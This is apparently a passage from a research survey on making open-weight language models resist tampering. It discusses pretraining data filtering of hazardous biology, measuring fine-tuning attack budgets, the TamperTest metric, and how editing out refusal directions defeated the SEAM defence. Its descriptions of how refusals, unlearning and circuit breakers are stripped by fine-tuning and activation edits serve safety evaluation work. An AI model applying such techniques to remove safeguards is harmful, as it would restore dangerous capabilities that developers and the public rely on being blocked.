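Refusals, unlearning and circuit breakers all try to block access to knowledge the model already has. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep the model from learning it, by filtering biology out of the 550 billion tokens on which they trained their models from scratch. They had a language model list the key terms in about 24,000 papers on hazardous biology. A program then searched every training document for these terms and flagged those that contained at least two, about 8% of the main dataset. The strongest filter removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

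These models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology text. That is many times more text than was used in the attacks that broke unlearned models, but only about 1/1,800 of the amount in the models' original training data. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The filtering results are compatible with TamperBench's because the two studies measured different things. Hossain and colleagues measured whether a model would answer harmful requests in detail, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured what it knew about one hazardous subject. A filtered model might comply with every request after six steps of fine-tuning and still give little help to someone making a pathogen. The same filtering would not stop it from writing threats or scams, which need no specialist knowledge.

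The 10,000-step figure warrants caution because it comes from the team that built the models, and earlier figures of that size fell sharply under outside testing. The unfiltered comparison model also scored only about 50% on WMDP-Bio, or about a third after correcting for guessing, so there was less knowledge to remove than in a large commercial model. A larger model might reconstruct more of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology and chemistry. Filtering out virology is also not an option for a company that wants its model to help virologists.

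Circuit breakers made the filtered models less able to use hazardous information from the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining circuit breakers with filtering. But none of their defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then gave it the relevant documents.

In one sense, no open-weight model can pass, because an attacker with enough data and computing power can teach it anything or train a new model from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore consider only attackers who spend much less than the original training cost. Passing a tampering test has to mean withstanding attacks up to some budget, so testers need a way to measure that budget.

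### Steps, texts and compute

The size of a fine-tuning attack is usually measured in training steps, but a step has no fixed size. Che's shortest attack took a single step on 64 texts, while Sheshadri and colleagues used 20 steps, all on the same two texts. Which attack is larger depends on whether steps or texts are counted. Learning rate matters too, since one large step can move the weights as far as ten small ones. A claim that a model "survives 500 steps" means little without the batch size, the learning rate and the kind of data.

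The amount of computation is easier to compare, because it covers both the number of steps and the amount of text in each. It also has to include the search for good settings. If an attacker tries 40 combinations of 64 steps each, the attack took 2,560 steps, even if the successful run took only 64. But once someone publishes settings that work, the next attacker needs only one run. The first attacker's total computation is the better guide to how long a new safeguard might last before it is broken, after which the computation later attackers need is more informative.

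For hazardous knowledge, a model that never had it can again serve as the baseline, this time in a ratio of costs:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\text{cost of restoring the knowledge}}{\text{cost of teaching it to a model without it}}$$

A value near 1 would mean that the treated model relearns no faster than a model that never had the knowledge, which is what removal should achieve. A value near 0 would mean that the knowledge was barely hidden. Twenty steps restored most of what Zephyr had unlearned, while 10,000 steps were not enough to teach O'Brien's filtered models, so the ratio for those unlearning methods is probably below 1 in 500. This estimate is rough because the models and the attacks differed. Both amounts of training should also be measured with the attack that needs the least training of any that can be found. Otherwise, a defence like TAR, which makes one kind of training unstable,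 could score close to 1 without removing anything.

The ratio doesn't work for refusals, since there is no equivalent model that lacks the ability to comply. A tester can at most compare how much effort it takes to break a defended model and an ordinary one.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure the whole course of an attack instead of the point at which the model fails. They argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state. Every 100 steps, they multiply the model's error rate on WMDP-Bio by its average score on three tests of general ability, and then take the area under the resulting curve:

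$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{safety}(t) \times \text{capability}(t)\; dt$$

Multiplying the two penalises a model that is safe only because it has stopped working. TAR therefore came last of 11 models, with a score of 0.145. Llama 3 with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and Llama 3 with circuit breakers scored 0.297.

Recording the whole curve is a good idea, but the single number is hard to interpret. The top score, 0.358, went to Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which had no special defence against tampering. A model can score well just by doing worse on hazardous biology than on other subjects, even if tampering changes nothing. TAR's average safety score of 0.917 is also suspicious, since it implies that the model answered only 8% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would give 25%, so the model was probably failing to give valid answers. An undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316,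 almost the same as the version with latent adversarial training. With only 100 questions in each test, the difference could easily be chance.

The ratings for safes that Qi and colleagues mention may be a better guide for reporting results. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a specified set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks. A developer could similarly report the most harmful result that full fine-tuning, LoRA and edits to refusal directions each achieved at several budgets, and how much the safeguard reduced the model's general ability.

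### Passing the attack that a model trained against

A rating of this kind would also show whether a defence covers attacks other than the one its developers had in mind. SEAM, one of the defences that Kuo and colleagues tested, tries to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model. It compares the gradient for learning harmful answers with the gradient for keeping ordinary abilities and trains the model until the two point in opposite directions:

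$$L_{\text{SEAM}} = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{harmful}},\; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{ordinary}}\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When it is close to −1, every step that makes the model more harmful also makes it less useful.

Someone who edits out a refusal direction follows neither gradient, which probably explains why such edits got the SEAM model to answer nearly all the HarmBench requests. The edits hardly reduced its general knowledge. Five of the 96 variants of the edit, chosen on separate prompts, were enough to get 90% of the requests answered. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete notion of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts and internal representations with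 fewer resources than fine-tuning takes.

Kuo and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B against the edit. The edit's success rate fell from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning still succeeded in about 77% of cases, as often as before. The training therefore can't have removed what both attacks bring out.

Defences sometimes work against attacks they weren't trained on. TAR was trained only against fine-tuning, but in its developers' own tests, editing out refusal directions raised its rate of harmful answers only from 5% to 26%, compared with 13% to 85% for the undefended model. This may be partly because TAR had lost so much general ability, with its knowledge score down from 68% to 47%. Latent adversarial training is more encouraging because it improved resistance to prompt attacks with much less loss of general ability.

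A model can pass a tampering test because its developers trained it for that test, even though it still has the unwanted knowledge. A tester can check for this by using a kind of attack that the developers left out of training, and by fine-tuning the model on text unrelated to the forbidden subject. If the knowledge comes back after either one, the safeguard had only suppressed it.
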